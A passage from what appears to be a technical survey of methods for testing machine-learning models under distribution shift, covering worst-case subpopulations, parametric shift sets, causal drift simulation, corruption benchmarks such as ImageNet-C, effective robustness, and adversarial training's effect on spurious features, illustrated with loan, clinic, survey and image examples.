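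Suppose the lender considers populations with a low-income share from 50% to 60% and a low-income repayment rate from 30% to 50%. The loan model makes the most errors when both are at their upper limits. Its error rate is then 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32, so its worst-case accuracy is 0.68. Without any limits, the worst-case accuracy would be 0, because a population could consist entirely of people the model gets wrong. The result is therefore informative only if the limits exclude absurd populations.

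### Worst-case subpopulations

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, build a test set from part of the existing test data. The tester chooses which variables must keep their distribution, which may change, and what proportion of the data to use, such as half. The method then finds the subset of that size with the highest expected loss, among those in which the fixed variables have the same distribution as in the full data.

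If income may change and the tester holds nothing fixed, the worst half of the applicants are the low earners, for whom the loan model's accuracy is 0.60. If the lender wants to keep the age distribution fixed, the method has to select half of each age group. Half of the applicants are young, and 80% of the young have low incomes, compared with 20% of the old. The selected young applicants can therefore all be low earners, but the selected old applicants have to include some high earners. Low earners then make up 70% of the selection, and if repayment depends only on income, accuracy is 0.705.

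When only income may change, the selection can't depend on who repaid. Otherwise, it could consist of exactly the applicants the model got wrong, which would change repayment behaviour as well as who applies. To examine repayment behaviour, a tester can fix income and let the outcome change. In the half of each income group where the model does worst, 80% of the low earners repay and 10% of the high earners default, so accuracy is 0.55. This test of concept drift needs no invented outcomes, but it works only because the old data contain both outcomes in both groups.

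Real data have too many variables to do these calculations by hand. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore train one model to predict the loss from the fixed and changeable variables. They train a second model to find, for each combination of fixed variables, the cutoff above which the worst cases lie. A correction based on the actual losses limits the effect of errors in these two models and lets the researchers calculate confidence intervals. The intervals widen quickly as the chosen proportion shrinks, because the estimate then depends on fewer records.

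The researchers applied the method to a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from 17 features of emergency patients. The model came from a hospital where doctors ordered one laboratory test for 11% of patients. The researchers held demographics and disease status constant but let test ordering change. In the 39% of the data where the model performed worst, the ordering rate was 23%, which matched the rate at a second hospital with similar patients. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate for that 39% and well within the estimate's confidence interval.

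This is better evidence than most simulations provide, because the second hospital's data were real. But it is a single comparison between two hospitals in the same network, and the researchers used the second hospital's ordering rate to choose the proportion. High accuracy was also easy to achieve, since only 2.1% of patients at the first hospital had sepsis and a model that never diagnosed it would have been right about the other 97.9%.

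The method also helped explain when the model would do badly. The correlation between having sepsis and having a test ordered was weaker in smaller subpopulations, where the model performed worse. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the model would deteriorate at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. A second model, trained to be stable under changes in test ordering, did better on its own worst subpopulations than the first did on its own, and the difference was significant at subpopulation proportions of 10% or less.

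No subpopulation can contain a situation that is absent from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an intensive care unit, where events occur that can't occur in an emergency department. A tester can make rare events in the emergency department data more common, but can't use that data to find out how the model would handle events that are missing from it.

### Parametric robustness sets

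A proportion such as 20% is a poor measure of how far the world would have to change. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) shows this with an invented clinic. Half of the clinic's patients are sick, and doctors order a laboratory test for 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. The test result is a noisy number that tends to be higher for sick patients. A model that uses the result and whether a doctor ordered the test diagnoses 75% of patients correctly. In the worst 20% subpopulation, every healthy patient gets tested and no sick patient does, a pattern no real clinic would produce.

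Thams and colleagues instead describe a change with a few adjustable numbers. They express the probability p that a patient is tested as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is about 1 for the sick patients and −1 for the healthy ones. They add δ₀ to the log-odds of all patients and also add δ₁ to those of the sick. Setting δ₀ to −1.05 and δ₁ to 0 lowers the testing rate from 73% to 49% among the sick and from 27% to 11% among the healthy, so the overall rate falls from 50% to 30%.

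They imagine a developer who refines the set with medical experts:

| Changes allowed | Worst case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any testing rates | All healthy and no sick patients tested | 16% |
| Any overall change, limited extra change for the sick | Nobody tested | 50% |
| Same change in log-odds for everyone, overall rate at least 30% | Testing falls to 30% | 69% |

The experts can reject as implausible a scenario in which a clinic tests only healthy people, and then one in which it tests nobody, so the final result is much more relevant than the 16%. But a developer who sees the accuracy at each round has a reason to keep calling scenarios implausible until the result looks good. Agreeing on the limits before calculating any accuracy would reduce this risk.

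#### Reweighting the clinic's patients

Importance weighting by disease and test status is enough to estimate the 69% without collecting data from new patients, because only the testing rates change. The table shows the calculation, using the example's probabilities.

| Patients | Old share | New share | Weight | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, tested | 36.6% | 24.4% | 0.67 | 93% |
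| Sick, not tested | 13.4% | 25.6% | 1.91 | 0% |
| Healthy, tested | 13.4% | 5.7% | 0.42 | 31% |
| Healthy, not tested | 36.6% | 44.3% | 1.21 | 100% |

The model uses the absence of a test as evidence of health, so it misses every sick patient whom the doctors don't test. These patients now count almost twice as much as before, which explains the fall in accuracy. A model without test orders as an input would avoid this exposure but lose information that is useful now.

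Reweighting becomes unreliable when a few records receive very large weights. In one calculation, Thams and colleagues compare reweighting with an approximation they propose, using a normally distributed quantity whose mean shifts. The variance of the reweighted estimate is only moderately higher than that of the approximation when the mean shifts by one standard deviation, but more than 800 times as high when it shifts by three.

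#### A second-order approximation

The approximation replaces the curve of average loss against δ with a parabola that has the same height, slope and curvature at δ = 0. If only one number changes, then

L(δ) ≈ L(0) + aδ + ½bδ²

The slope a and the curvature b are averages of covariances, which the model's tester can estimate from the original data. For an overall change in testing, a is the covariance between the loss and being tested, calculated among patients with the same disease status and then averaged. If tested patients have lower losses than otherwise similar untested ones, a is negative and more testing would reduce the loss. The curvature b is calculated in the same way, but with the squared difference between a patient's test status and the expected testing rate in place of the test status.

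In the clinic, each wrong diagnosis counts as a loss of 1, and L(0) is 0.252, a is −0.024 and b is 0.074. For δ₀ = −1.05, the formula gives a loss of 0.252 + 0.025 + 0.041 = 0.318, or an accuracy of 68.2%, close to the true 68.8%. For δ₀ = −4, when hardly anyone gets tested, the formula gives an accuracy of about 6%, but the true value is 52%, so the approximation is suitable only for small shifts.

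The approximation is also faster to maximize. When a shift has many adjustable numbers, finding the combination that maximizes the reweighted loss is generally hard, because the search can stop at a combination that is worse than those near it but not the worst overall. If the overall size of the shift is limited, existing algorithms can maximize the approximation efficiently.

#### The image experiment

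Thams and colleagues tested both approaches on a classifier that predicts gender from pictures of faces. They used a generative network to produce artificial faces with chosen attributes, such as baldness, glasses or lipstick. A shift could change how common each attribute was in groups such as young women or old men, which gave 31 adjustable numbers. The researchers could check every estimate by generating new faces under the shift. They repeated the search with 100 validation sets, and the table shows the averages.

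| | Worst shift found with the approximation | Worst shift found by reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the shift | 0.912 | 0.912 |
| Estimated accuracy after it | 0.863 | 0.821 |
| True accuracy after it | 0.874 | 0.889 |
| Time for the search | 0.01 seconds | 2.14 seconds |

The approximation found the more damaging shift in 96% of the runs. Reweighting overestimated the drop in accuracy, probably because the search tended to select shifts whose estimated accuracy was low by chance. Similarly, developers who choose the best of many models on a validation set tend to overestimate its accuracy.

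A typical worst-case shift made baldness more common among older women and less common among men, and lipstick less common among women. It lowered accuracy by about 3.8 percentage points, more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. This suggests that the classifier relied on these attributes. When the size limit was four times as large, accuracy fell by 23 points on average, so whether the classifier seems robust depends largely on the limit.

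The experiment covers only changes in how often attributes occur together. Thams and colleagues note that their method doesn't immediately extend to changes in how images look when the attributes stay the same, such as those caused by a new camera. The tester must also have recorded the relevant attributes. If the chosen shifts leave out an important real change, the worst case will look better than it should.

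### Weakening one link in a mental-health survey

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* applies a similar idea to concept drift. The researchers, from Laval University, trained a classifier on a survey of technology workers to predict whether a person has sought treatment for a mental-health condition. They then built an artificial population in which they could change the reasons people seek treatment.

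They first used an algorithm to test which survey answers remain related when others are held constant, and used the results to derive a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. They added some constraints, for example that nothing in the survey influences a person's age. They then fitted an equation for each variable that has causes in the graph. They could generate as many artificial respondents as they wanted by drawing random values for the variables without causes and calculating the rest from the equations. The classifier did about as well on these respondents as on real ones not used in training.

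In their main scenario, people still report that their mental health interferes with their work, but increasingly treat themselves instead of seeking professional help. The researchers represented this by multiplying the coefficient that links work interference to treatment by 1 + δ. They lowered δ from 0 to −0.5 in 20 equal steps, so the link ended at half its original strength. They changed only the equation for treatment, so the distribution of the inputs stayed the same.

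The researchers judged the classifier mainly by its precision, the share of its "sought treatment" predictions that were correct. About half of the respondents had sought treatment, so random guessing would have a precision of about 0.5. The researchers set a minimum of 0.7, which is 40% higher. They defined the breaking point as the smallest change that pushes precision below this minimum. Using a moving average over 300 respondents, they placed it near δ = −0.35.

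The researchers then repeated the simulation 50 times with different random draws, counting a breaking point only when precision stayed below 0.7 for three steps in a row. The average breaking point was −0.327, with a 95% interval from −0.444 to −0.206. The classifier might therefore fail when the link weakens by about a fifth, or only when it weakens by more than two fifths. The researchers appropriately describe the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

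#### How stable the breaking point is

The table shows selected steps from one detailed run, with 500 artificial respondents at each step. The last two columns come from a comparison in which the researchers kept the causal link unchanged and randomly shuffled a growing share of the answers about interference with work.

| Step | δ | Precision after weakening the link | Share of answers shuffled | Precision after shuffling |
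|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.783 | 0% | 0.783 |
| 6 | −0.150 | 0.683 | 30% | 0.704 |
| 7 | −0.175 | 0.749 | 35% | 0.709 |
| 10 | −0.250 | 0.707 | 50% | 0.701 |
| 11 | −0.275 | 0.678 | 55% | 0.643 |
| 12 | −0.300 | 0.644 | 60% | 0.635 |
| 13 | −0.325 | 0.676 | 65% | 0.641 |
| 14 | −0.350 | 0.717 | 70% | 0.650 |
| 20 | −0.500 | 0.688 | 100% | 0.545 |

According to the paper, precision stays above 0.7 until δ reaches −0.30, but in this run it was already below 0.7 at −0.15 and −0.275, and above it again at −0.35, the supposed breaking point. The breaking point would be −0.15 if defined as the first step below the minimum, or −0.275 under the rule of three steps in a row. Much of this variation is probably noise, because each precision figure is based on roughly 270 positive predictions and typically moves by almost three percentage points by chance.

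The paper also reports that recall, the share of treatment seekers the classifier identified, remained stable. In the detailed run, however, recall fell from 0.833 to 0.733, about as much as precision did. That run shows a clear overall decline, but it doesn't support the claim that only precision suffered.

#### What the monitors registered

Input monitors gave no reliable signal during this simulation. A monitor based on the overall structure of the inputs never raised an alert. Another monitor, which compared each input feature's distribution with its original distribution, raised an alert for at least one feature at 14 of the 21 steps. These alerts were false, because the inputs hadn't really changed, and some came before precision had fallen. The paper's claim that no such monitor raises an alert is therefore too strong.

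A separate test compared the share of people seeking treatment with its original value. The paper reports that the test's p-values, which measure how surprising a difference would be if nothing had changed, stayed well above 0.05 at every step, but the p-value at step 12 was 0.004. This was probably due to chance, since 21 independent tests would produce at least one value that low about 8% of the time even if nothing had changed, and the next step's p-value was 1.000. The low value doesn't affect the conclusion about input monitors, because this test requires labels.

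The input monitors were bound to fail because the researchers designed the drift to leave the inputs unchanged. The simulation shows that a classifier can get much worse under such drift, but not how often real drift leaves the inputs unchanged.

#### Comparison with noise and with feature importance

Shuffling the answers lowered precision more than weakening the link did at 18 of the 20 steps after the start. The researchers conclude that causal drift produces a different and more realistic kind of failure. They have good reason to expect this, because shuffling gives people answers that don't fit the rest of their questionnaires. But the two scales have no common unit, so their steps can't be compared directly. Step 10 pairs a link weakened by a quarter with shuffling half of the answers, and the last step pairs a link at half strength with answers that carry no information. Shuffling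 would probably have looked less damaging if the researchers had chosen smaller steps for it.

They also ranked the features with SHAP, which scores how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions, and weakened the links of the top five one at a time. Only interference with work had a breaking point. Weakening the other four links, even by half, caused no lasting fall below 0.7. A model's reliance on a feature is therefore not enough to show that a given change will do unacceptable damage.

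The paper presents this as a distinction that SHAP can't reveal. But SHAP already ranked the right feature first, giving interference with work a score of 2.06 and the next feature 0.34. The simulation added an estimate of how much weakening the classifier could tolerate.

#### Dependence on the fitted population

With three other causal graphs, one deliberately implausible, the breaking point ranged from −0.30 to −0.40. The choice of graph made less difference than random variation between runs. But all four versions used the same kinds of equation and the same survey, so they could all be wrong in the same way if the real effect of interference with work takes a form that these equations can't represent.

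The more serious limitation is that the researchers generated the drift with a model they had fitted themselves. They checked their software on a small artificial dataset with a known causal graph, but ran the drift simulation on only one real dataset and didn't compare it with a later survey. They therefore estimated what would happen to this classifier if people began to treat themselves and nothing else changed. Real changes in attitudes to treatment could also alter how people answer the other questions.

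### Synthetic test data

Even when a tester knows which population to expect, the old data may contain too few similar people for reweighting to work. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues, 2023) introduced 3S testing, which trains a generative model on the test records. The tester then specifies a new distribution for some features, such as the ages in an older population, and the generative model fills in the remaining features and the labels. It can do this for rare groups by using patterns learned from everyone else.

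Researchers used US cancer records to estimate how seven kinds of classifier would perform on British patients. They took some basic features from the British data and generated the rest. Their accuracy estimates were off by 2.3 percentage points on average, compared with 18.0 points when they resampled real US records to match the British features, and 25.8 points when they used the US test accuracy.

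These are large improvements, but the researchers had real British data showing how the population differed. A tester preparing for future changes would have to guess what they will be. The method also assumes that the links between the shifted features and everything else stay the same, and the researchers explicitly exclude concept drift. If British patients had responded differently to the same disease, the generated labels would still have followed the American pattern.

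*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses generative models to change, for example, the type of scanner that appears to have taken an X-ray, while largely preserving the patient's anatomy. This covers changes in appearance that can't be reproduced by altering how often attributes occur. As with any generated test, someone has to check that the altered images are still valid and their labels still correct.

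### What a tester has to supply

All of these tests require someone to specify a plausible change, its size and a tolerance. The survey researchers imagined workers treating themselves, while Subbaswamy and colleagues learned from a second hospital how much test ordering could differ. A lender could look at how much repayment rates moved in earlier recessions. Such evidence makes a test more credible, but a limit based on past changes will be too narrow if the next change is larger.

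The chosen tolerance can affect the result of a test as much as the change itself. In the detailed run of the survey simulation, where a breaking point requires three steps in a row below the minimum precision, a minimum of 0.70 puts the breaking point at −0.275. Raising the minimum to 0.75 moves it to −0.125, and lowering it to 0.65 leaves no breaking point, even when the link has lost half its strength. A tester who chooses the minimum after seeing the curve can therefore make the same classifier look fragile or robust.

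The tester also has to decide which loss to measure. Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, give the example of an emergency room with a limited supply of a treatment. The model predicts poorly for one type of patient, but these patients almost never need the treatment, so the mistakes hardly matter. It predicts better for another type, but their needs vary widely, so small mistakes can send the treatment to the wrong person. A shift towards the first type would lower accuracy the most, but a shift towards the second would lead to worse decisions. On real data, they often found that the worst shift for one measure differed considerably from the worst shift for another.

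The same thing can happen to the lender. If the share of low-income applicants falls from 50% to 20%, the loan model's accuracy rises from 0.775 to 0.88 because the model predicts better for high earners. But the lender now approves 80% of applicants, and the share of applicants who receive a loan and default rises from 2.5% to 4%. Someone who measured only accuracy would conclude that the model had improved.

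To decide which problem to deal with first, the lender needs to know how likely each one is as well as how much it would lower accuracy. Storing half of the high earners as low earners would lower accuracy by 22.5 percentage points, while a rise in low-income repayment to 70% would lower it by 15. If the lender thinks the fault has a 1% chance of happening next year and the drift a 20% chance, the expected losses are about 0.2 points and 3 points. The drift then deserves more attention, although the model is more exposed to the fault. Well-chosen tests can measure the drops in accuracy, but the lender has to estimate the probabilities from the history of its database and its borrowers.

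## Whether robustness scores predict performance under real change

A tester who blurs a photograph already knows its correct label, so testing on altered data takes little work. Collecting and labelling photographs from a new place or a later year takes much more. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call deliberate alterations of existing images synthetic shifts, and differences between sets of unmodified images natural shifts. Developers often report scores on synthetic shifts, hoping they also predict performance on natural shifts. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from image classifiers.

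### Corruption benchmarks

The best-known synthetic test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. A program alters the ImageNet test photographs and keeps their labels. *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) groups the fifteen corruptions into noise, blur, weather (such as artificial snow) and digital effects (such as heavy compression). Unlike an attacker's changes, these corruptions do not depend on the classifier being tested. A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, uses sequences of subtly altered images and counts how often the prediction changes from one image to the next.

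Testers usually average a model's accuracy over all the corruptions, which can hide a serious weakness. A model that gets 70% right under fourteen corruptions and 10% under the fifteenth averages 66%.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues give the example of a model whose accuracy falls from 80% on ordinary photographs to 75% on shifted ones, and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The 90% model is still slightly better on the shifted photographs, but it lost 14 points instead of 5. To separate robustness from general quality, they compare each model with what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect:

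ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on ordinary data, acc₂ is its accuracy on shifted data, and ρ is its effective robustness. The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected from a line fitted to models trained without special measures for robustness. Suppose the line predicts 68% for a model with an ordinary accuracy of 80%, and 81% for one with 90%. If the first model scores 75% on shifted data and the second scores 76%, their effective robustness is +7 and −5 points.

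A developer can raise effective robustness by making a model worse on ordinary data, so Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, or how much an intervention changes accuracy on shifted data. A useful intervention has to improve both measures. If a database fault stores a tenth of the high earners as low earners, the loan model's accuracy is 0.73. Replacing it with a model that always predicts repayment would remove the drop in accuracy, but the relative robustness would be 0.675 − 0.73 = −0.055.

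### The evidence from 204 image classifiers

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 with some measure meant to make them robust, and 30 trained on much more data than usual. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, which other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and against unusual backgrounds. People classify ImageNet and ImageNetV2 about equally well, so a perfect model should lose very little accuracy from one to the other.

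Every standard model did worse on ImageNetV2, and its ordinary accuracy predicted the size of the drop almost perfectly. Most methods meant to increase robustness didn't change this relationship. Training on much more data helped some models, and the more accurate ones gained up to about two points in effective robustness, which is accuracy on ImageNetV2 beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts. But one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

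Robustness to synthetic shifts was a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. If these quantities are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.24 means that the model with higher effective robustness to corruptions also has higher effective robustness on ImageNetV2 in about 58% of random pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Measurement noise may have lowered the correlations because models differed so little in effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but the other natural shifts led to similar conclusions.

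The exceptions suggest that a synthetic test can predict a natural change that resembles it. In one test, models had to classify the worst frame from a short stretch of video in which all the frames looked alike to people. Adversarially trained models, which are designed to resist small changes like those between neighbouring frames, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points on two such datasets. But their average relative robustness was negative on both, so the ordinary networks they came from still classified more of these frames correctly.

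Results were better on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and a relative robustness of 5.7. Training on synthetically altered images also helped.

No single synthetic score predicted performance under every natural shift. Scores for brightness and blur were among the better predictors of performance on datasets such as ImageNetV2, but models trained on brightened or blurred images gained little effective robustness on those datasets. A score can therefore help predict performance under natural shift even when training to improve the score adds little robustness to that shift.

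### Choosing corruptions that predict better

Laugros and colleagues report that earlier work by Hendrycks and colleagues found robustness to artificial blur to be highly predictive of robustness to real blur. One would expect a synthetic test to work in this case, because artificial blur closely imitates real blur.

When a tester doesn't know which natural change to expect, a varied set of corruptions seems to work better than a narrow one. Laugros and colleagues measured how much training a network on one of 40 corruptions helped with each of the others. They used the results to sort the corruptions into six categories, most of which people can recognise, such as blurs, changes in lighting and colour distortions. Across 21 models, robustness to two corruptions from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions from different categories, so different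 kinds of blur in a benchmark measure much the same thing.

They then generated random benchmarks and calculated how well the average drop in accuracy on each predicted the drop on natural test sets. The table compares these random benchmarks with one they selected for its balance and with two existing benchmarks. ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs that earlier networks got wrong.

| Natural test set | Six corruptions from two categories | Eighteen from all six categories | Their selected benchmark | Two existing benchmarks |
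|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.667 | 0.729 | 0.726 | 0.642 and 0.561 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.635 | 0.707 | 0.691 | 0.565 and 0.437 |
| ObjectNet | 0.695 | 0.796 | 0.814 | 0.807 and 0.823 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.691 | 0.785 | 0.794 | 0.857 and 0.920 |

Variety helped in every row, although part of the gain comes from using more corruptions. With six corruptions in both cases, drawing them from six categories instead of two raised the correlation for ObjectNet from 0.695 to 0.757. The selected benchmark was clearly better than the existing ones for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R but worse for ImageNetV2, so the best choice of benchmark still depends on the natural change.

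### Artificial and real weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether performance under synthetic corruptions predicts performance in real bad weather. It used models that divide photographs of streets into regions such as road, car and pedestrian. The researchers compared the models' performance under the fifteen standard corruptions, at medium strength, with their performance on real photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog. The correlation was 0.759 for the average over all corruptions and slightly higher for each model's worst corruption. Correlations for particular kinds of weather varied much more.

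| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The frost corruption lays a partly transparent picture of ice over the photograph, yet it predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Artificial snow was the best predictor in the table, though it doesn't look much like real snow either. How realistic a corruption looks to people is evidently a poor guide to how useful it is. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that developers needn't photograph shifted conditions, but that goes too far for a developer worried about driving at night.

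These correlations also compare raw performance, which can make a synthetic test look more useful than it is. In the invented example below, a typical model loses 30 points on corrupted photographs and 12 on new ones. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted photographs | Accuracy on new photographs | Effective robustness to corruption | Effective robustness on new photographs |
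|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 34 | 49 | +4 | +1 |
| B | 70 | 36 | 59 | −4 | +1 |
| C | 80 | 54 | 67 | +4 | −1 |
| D | 90 | 56 | 77 | −4 | −1 |

Models' accuracy on corrupted photographs has a correlation of 0.92 with their accuracy on new photographs. But their effective robustness, meaning accuracy beyond what their ordinary accuracy predicts, has a correlation of 0 between the two tests. The corruption test therefore predicts accuracy on new photographs only because models with higher ordinary accuracy do better on both. Ordinary accuracy alone is a better predictor, with a correlation above 0.99.

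This probably explains part of the difference between Taori and colleagues' weak correlations and the stronger ones that others found, but it can't explain all of it. General quality affects performance in every kind of weather, so it doesn't account for the gap between 0.867 for snow and 0.270 for night.

### Models trained on web-scale data

Many recent models learn from large collections of web images, which already include blurred, compressed and snowy photographs. *LAION-C* (2025) reports that these models score close to the maximum on the older benchmarks. Their high scores could mean that they cope better with unfamiliar images, or that their training data already included the test distortions.

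The paper introduces six new distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on the web-scale dataset LAION. They were hard for many models, including then-current versions of Gemini and GPT-4o. In a laboratory comparison, however, the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers. People used to outperform models on such tests.

The result is evidence that the progress doesn't come only from models having seen the test distortions before. It also means that a corruption score is hard to interpret without knowing the training data. If a model has trained on millions of blurred photographs, a blur test measures ordinary generalization to familiar inputs. That may be all a developer needs if the camera in use produces blur, but the score is weak evidence of how the model would handle a change absent from its training data.

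### Adversarial training and spurious features

Adversarial training makes a model rely less on patterns that a small change can reverse. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue that it can also make a model rely more on spurious features, such as the water behind a water bird. An attacker limited to small changes can't easily make a lake look like a forest, so the background is a relatively safe cue during an attack. The cue fails under natural shifts, such as when someone photographs the same bird on land.

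They first show this for linear regression on normally distributed data. For a model with weights θ, the worst squared error that an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can cause is

(|Y − θ·X| + ε‖θ‖₂)²

Here θ·X is the model's prediction and ‖θ‖₂ is the ℓ2 size of the weights. Spreading the weight over more features can therefore limit the damage. Suppose a core feature, which determines the answer, and a spurious feature always have the same value in the training data. A weight of 1 on the core feature has an ℓ2 size of 1. A weight of 0.5 on each feature gives the same predictions but has an ℓ2 size of 0.71, so adversarial training favors it. If the two features later differ, half of the prediction depends on the spurious one.

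With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker's effect depends on the sum of the absolute weights instead. That sum is 1 whether or not the model uses the spurious feature, so using it doesn't reduce the attacker's effect. But if the spurious feature's values are three times as large, a model relying on it needs a weight of only 1/3 to make the same predictions, which cuts the attacker's effect by two thirds.

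Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained image classifiers, ten trained against ℓ2 attacks and ten against ℓ∞ attacks. They measured how much accuracy each model lost when objects appeared on random backgrounds instead of backgrounds from the same class. Nine of the ℓ2 models and five of the ℓ∞ models lost more accuracy than ordinary networks did. One ℓ2 model lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart. On a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water, all ten ℓ2 models and six ℓ∞ models depended more on the usual background than ordinary networks did.

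A corruption benchmark wouldn't have revealed this problem. The adversarially trained models kept about the same share of their ordinary accuracy on ImageNet-C as standard models did, but a smaller share on ObjectNet, which breaks associations between objects and their backgrounds. The noise and blur in ImageNet-C affect the bird and the lake equally, so the lake still indicates a water bird.

Robust accuracy can rise because a network relies on a spurious feature. Moayeri and colleagues gave most images from five CIFAR-10 classes a slight red tint and most images from the other five a green one. The more reliably the tint indicated the class, the more accurate the trained network was under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. A tester who saw only the improved score could not tell that the network depended on a tint that might not indicate the class in new data.

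#### When perturbations help

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, find conditions under which this trade-off disappears. In their setting, a core feature always agrees with the label, while a spurious feature agrees with it in a fraction ζ of the training examples. This fraction measures the strength of the spurious correlation, and at 0.5 the spurious feature carries no information about the label.

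Feature separability measures how easily a classifier can tell a feature's two groups apart. For a single number that averages μ in one group and −μ in the other, with standard deviation σ in both, it is

m = μ²/σ²

With σ = 1, group averages of 1 and −1 give a separability of 1, and a classifier can reach 84% accuracy. Averages of 2 and −2 give a separability of 4 and an accuracy of 98%.

Wang and colleagues train a linear classifier, use it to make one-step adversarial changes to the training data, and train another classifier on the result. They then compare the two on data where ζ is 0.5. When the spurious correlation was moderate, small ℓ∞ changes improved accuracy on these data over a broad range of separabilities. When the correlation was strong, they helped only if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one, and they made the classifier worse if the spurious feature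 was easier to separate. Changes with an ℓ2 budget gave no consistent improvement.

A rough calculation suggests why ℓ∞ changes can help. An ℓ∞ attack shifts every feature by the same amount, here 0.01, so a weak signal loses a larger share of its strength than a strong one. The spurious signal's strength is its average among examples with the same label, (2ζ − 1)μ.

| Core average | Spurious average | ζ | Strength of spurious signal | Share the core signal loses | Share the spurious signal loses |
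|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 1% | 5% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.8 | 1% | 0.6% |

In the top two rows, the attack weakens the spurious signal more, which pushes the new classifier towards the core feature. In the bottom row, it does the reverse. An ℓ2 attack changes the heavily weighted features most, so it doesn't disproportionately reduce a weak signal.

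The theory covers only linear classifiers on normally distributed data, and Wang and colleagues confirmed it on artificial data of the same kind. Ordinary adversarial training, with a new attack at every step, produced similar patterns on this data. They didn't test real images, where separability is hard to measure, so a developer can't yet use these conditions to predict whether adversarial training will help a particular image classifier.

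### Models that age

Change over time is a natural shift that affects almost every model in use. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained many kinds of neural network on data up to a given date and tested them on data from later periods. The models predicted sex from 37,921 American school portraits (1905 to 2013), star ratings from 300,000 Amazon reviews (2014 to 2023), and subject categories from the titles and abstracts of scientific papers (2000 to 2025).

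On the portraits, the networks that were most accurate at first lost the most accuracy. Convolutional networks, which search the whole image for small local patterns, reached almost 93% on portraits from the period covered by their training data, but averaged only about 79% on later ones. A small multilayer perceptron, which isn't designed around how pixels fit together, fell from 69.3% to about 62%. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that the convolutional networks picked up details specific to the training period, such as hairstyles, which later changed.

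They conclude that the model with the best held-out score is often the least robust. This is true if robustness means a small drop in accuracy, but on average the convolutional networks were still far more accurate on later portraits. About half of the portraits show each sex, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The convolutional networks lost roughly a third of their advantage over guessing, and the perceptron lost slightly more than a third. A school that needed accurate labels would have been wrong to choose the perceptron for its stability.

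The researchers also tested encoders that other developers had trained on large image collections, including two trained on images and text from the web. They left the encoders' weights unchanged and trained only a final layer. These models lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points, less than the convolutional networks did. This may be partly because the encoders' original training data already included photographs from the later decades.

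The results for text show that stability in one setting doesn't carry over to another. DeBERTa-v3, a language encoder, had the smallest increase in error of any model on the Amazon reviews, but on the scientific papers it lost 6.5 points, while most models lost about three. So even a test on real later data can mislead if the task is different.

The comparison has other limits. The types of network differ in size as well as design, the text models all depend on encoders trained elsewhere, and the researchers did no formal significance tests. They also didn't separate concept drift from covariate shift, so the results don't show which kind of change lowered performance.

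### Distance and probability for a single prediction

Some robustness scores apply to a single prediction instead of a whole model. A common one is the distance from an input to the nearest adversarial example, on the assumption that a prediction is safer when that example is further away. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue that this distance isn't enough to determine how likely an accidental change is to alter the prediction.

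One reason is that some inputs have larger errors than others. Suppose two applicants each have a recorded income of 31,000, which is 1,000 above the loan model's cutoff. The first applicant's figure comes from a payroll system with a typical error of 200. The second applicant is self-employed and estimated the figure, with a typical error of 1,000. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that the true income falls below the cutoff is less than one in a million for the first applicant and 16% for the second, although the distance to the cutoff is the same.

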